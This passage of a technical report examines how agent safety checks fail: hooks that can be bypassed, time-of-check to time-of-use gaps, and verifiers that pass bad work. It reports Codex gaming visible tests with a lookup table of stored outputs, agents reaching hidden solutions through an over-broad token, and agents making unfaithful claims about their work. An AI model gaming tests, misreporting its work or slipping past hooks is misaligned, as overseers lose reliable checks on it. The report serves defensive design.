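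The `SubagentStop` event fires when a subagent finishes, and a hook that exits with code 2 sends the subagent back to work. In the invented web shop, a hook could search the code for remaining uses of every function that the clean-up subagent had removed. It would find the call in `refund_report.py` and return that line to the subagent before the orchestrator received the report "Removed the unused function".

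A hook enforces only what its script tests. Anthropic's deletion example checks for the exact text `rm -rf`, so it would miss `rm -fr`, which does the same thing. It also blocks the removal of a temporary build folder, even though deleting it is probably harmless. The file-protection script reads the path from an editing tool's input, so it would not stop a shell command that overwrites the same file. Neither script would have blocked the PocketOS command, a web request containing the word `volumeDelete`.

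A better hook for that case would extract the volume's ID, query Railway for the environments that use it, and block the call if they included production or if Railway didn't respond. An agent could still bypass the hook by putting the request in a program and running the program. Railway can enforce limits however a command is worded. It already offers tokens that work only for one project or one environment, and with a token limited to staging, the request to delete a production volume should have failed.

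### When the state changes after the check

Suppose a subagent looks up a volume at 2:00 p.m. and correctly reports that only staging uses it. At 2:10, a colleague connects the volume to production. At 2:15, the orchestrator relies on the report and deletes the volume. Checking the report against the subagent's transcript wouldn't reveal the problem, because the report was correct when the subagent made it and the volume's use changed afterward. A stale memory causes the same problem over weeks instead of minutes.

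If the state changes between a check and the action that relies on it, the check may no longer hold. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 66 tasks for studying the flaw in agents that use tools. It tests three countermeasures, which are rewriting prompts, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing tools so that less can happen between steps. Together, they reduced the share of executed runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

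The gap can also occur within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes cases where a page changes after a browser agent chooses a button but before the click arrives. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only these two papers on the subject, and neither is specifically about coding agents.

Asking for approval lengthens the gap between the check and the action, because people take time to answer. With SABER, the state could change while the user reads the question, and the confirmed action would then run without another check. Claude Code has a similar weakness when a hook and a permission prompt apply to the same call. The hook runs first, so if the user takes ten minutes to answer, its check is ten minutes old when the action is approved.

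The system should therefore check the state one last time after the user approves the action, and ask again if it differs from what the user saw. Making the condition part of the action is safer still, because the service can then refuse if something has changed. For example, an agent replacing a branch on a server can use `git push --force-with-lease` to name the commit it expects to find there, and Git rejects the push if the branch has moved. A deletion command could similarly require the name of the environment, which the service would check against its own records at the moment of deletion.

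### Checks that pass bad work

A gate can also run at the right moment, read the right state and still let bad work through. This is a particular danger when agents write the checks, because a check that accepts everything will accept the correct answer and appear to work until someone gives it a wrong one.

The K2 team ran into this kind of problem when a coding agent built 9,220 science tasks for training, each with a reference solution and a verifier, a program that scores answers. According to *K2-Horizon*, the team tested that every verifier accepted the reference solution and gave zero to empty, wrong, malformed, truncated and partly correct answers. A developer can test a deletion hook similarly by sending it a request to delete a production volume, with the real deletion command disabled.

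An agent can also make the same mistake in both the solution and the verifier, so the verifier accepts the wrong solution and rejects other agents' correct answers. The K2 team therefore required that the two share no code for deriving the answer, and added a third check that puts the answer back into the original problem. If every agent that attempted a task gave the same "wrong" answer, the team took this as a sign that the verifier might be at fault.

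A check is also useless if the agent can access the answers. The K2 team gave its sandboxes a GitHub token so that agents could make more requests. Like Crane's token, it initially gave more access than anyone intended, and agents could find solutions to the tasks in the team's private repositories.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long programming tasks, treats the agent's code as potentially hostile. Its verifier rebuilds the program from source and runs it under an account that can't read the expected outputs or write the score. It also stops the agent's processes before calculating the result. In one task, the agent has to write a program that works out the layout of web pages. Most elements on a page have the same value for one property, so a program that always printed that value would often get that property right. The verifier gives credit for an element only if all its layout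 values are correct.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when agents work towards visible tests. It gave agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database or an operating-system kernel. The visible tests covered each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined those features the way a real user would.

In one task, the agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its own compiler only recognised each test program and looked up the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

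Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that chose between versions had access only to the visible scores, so it discarded the compiler and kept the table.

Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping results could not use columns from joined tables. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfied the test but not its purpose. That label seems too strong for the database, where the agent may have just failed at something harder. The distinction matters little for a gate, since both programs would have passed it.

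The gap tended to grow with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points for the database but widened it by 25 points for the compiler. A team that checks an agent's work before deployment should therefore keep some tests where the agent can't read or change them. The gate itself needs the same protection. Anthropic's example puts the file-protection script in the project's `.claude` folder, which is not on the script's list of protected paths, so the hook alone would not stop an agent from editing it.

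### When a check is worth its cost

None of the works above gives a general rule for when to check. The following rule is this report's own and comes from comparing expected losses.

Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong and *L* the loss that catching the error would avoid. Without a check, the expected loss is *p·L*. A check costs *c* every time and catches a wrong claim with probability *d*, so it leaves an expected loss of *p·(1−d)·L*. If the claim is right, which has probability *1−p*, the check raises a false alarm at rate *f*, and each false alarm costs *r*. Checking is worthwhile if its total cost is lower than the loss without it, which simplifies to:

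**p·d·L > c + (1−p)·f·r**

The table applies the rule to a variable name that a subagent reported and to the deletion of a database. All the inputs are invented.

| Quantity | Variable name | Database deletion |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance that the claim is wrong | 5% | 1% |
| *d*, chance that the check catches it | 95% | 90% |
| *L*, loss avoided | 1 minute | 200 hours |
| *c*, cost of checking | 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
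| *f*, false-alarm rate | 1% | 5% |
| *r*, cost of a false alarm | 1 minute | 30 minutes |
| Expected benefit, *p·d·L* | 2.9 seconds | 108 minutes |
| Expected cost, *c + (1−p)·f·r* | 10.6 seconds | 3.5 minutes |

Checking the variable name separately isn't worthwhile if the compiler will report a wrong name a minute later. In Python, the mistake could stay hidden until a monthly report fails. If that wasted two hours of work, the expected time saved by checking would rise to almost six minutes, and the agent should check.

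Checking before the deletion is worthwhile even if only one such claim in about 3,100 is wrong. If the deletion could be undone by restoring the database in one hour, the check would save an average of only 32 seconds, less than the time spent on it. An automatic lookup that took a second and raised no false alarms would still be worthwhile. But the loss is limited to an hour only if somebody notices the mistake while the deletion can still be undone.

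*p* is usually a guess. In the SWE-chat sample, about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful, so 1% may be optimistic for something an agent has merely asserted. The rule also uses average losses, so a company that could not survive losing its database should check at a lower *p* than the formula gives.

The value of *d* depends on the source of the check's evidence. If Cursor's agent had reread its own plan, it would have found "staging" again, so *d* would have been close to zero however carefully it read. For the C compiler, the visible tests were just as useless, because the table contained their answers. When *d* is zero, the expected benefit is zero, and even a check that takes little effort isn't worth running.

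The rule compares a check with no check, so a poor check can pass when the possible loss is large. The strict model reviewers in the twenty-request experiments were wrong about half the time. With *d* and *f* both at 50%, a check before the database deletion would still be expected to save 60 minutes and use about 17. But tossing a coin would do equally well, since blocking half of all deletions at random also prevents half of the bad ones. It is better to choose the check that saves the most time after subtracting the time it uses. With the figures in the table, looking up the volume has a net saving of about 104 minutes, compared with 43 for the coin.
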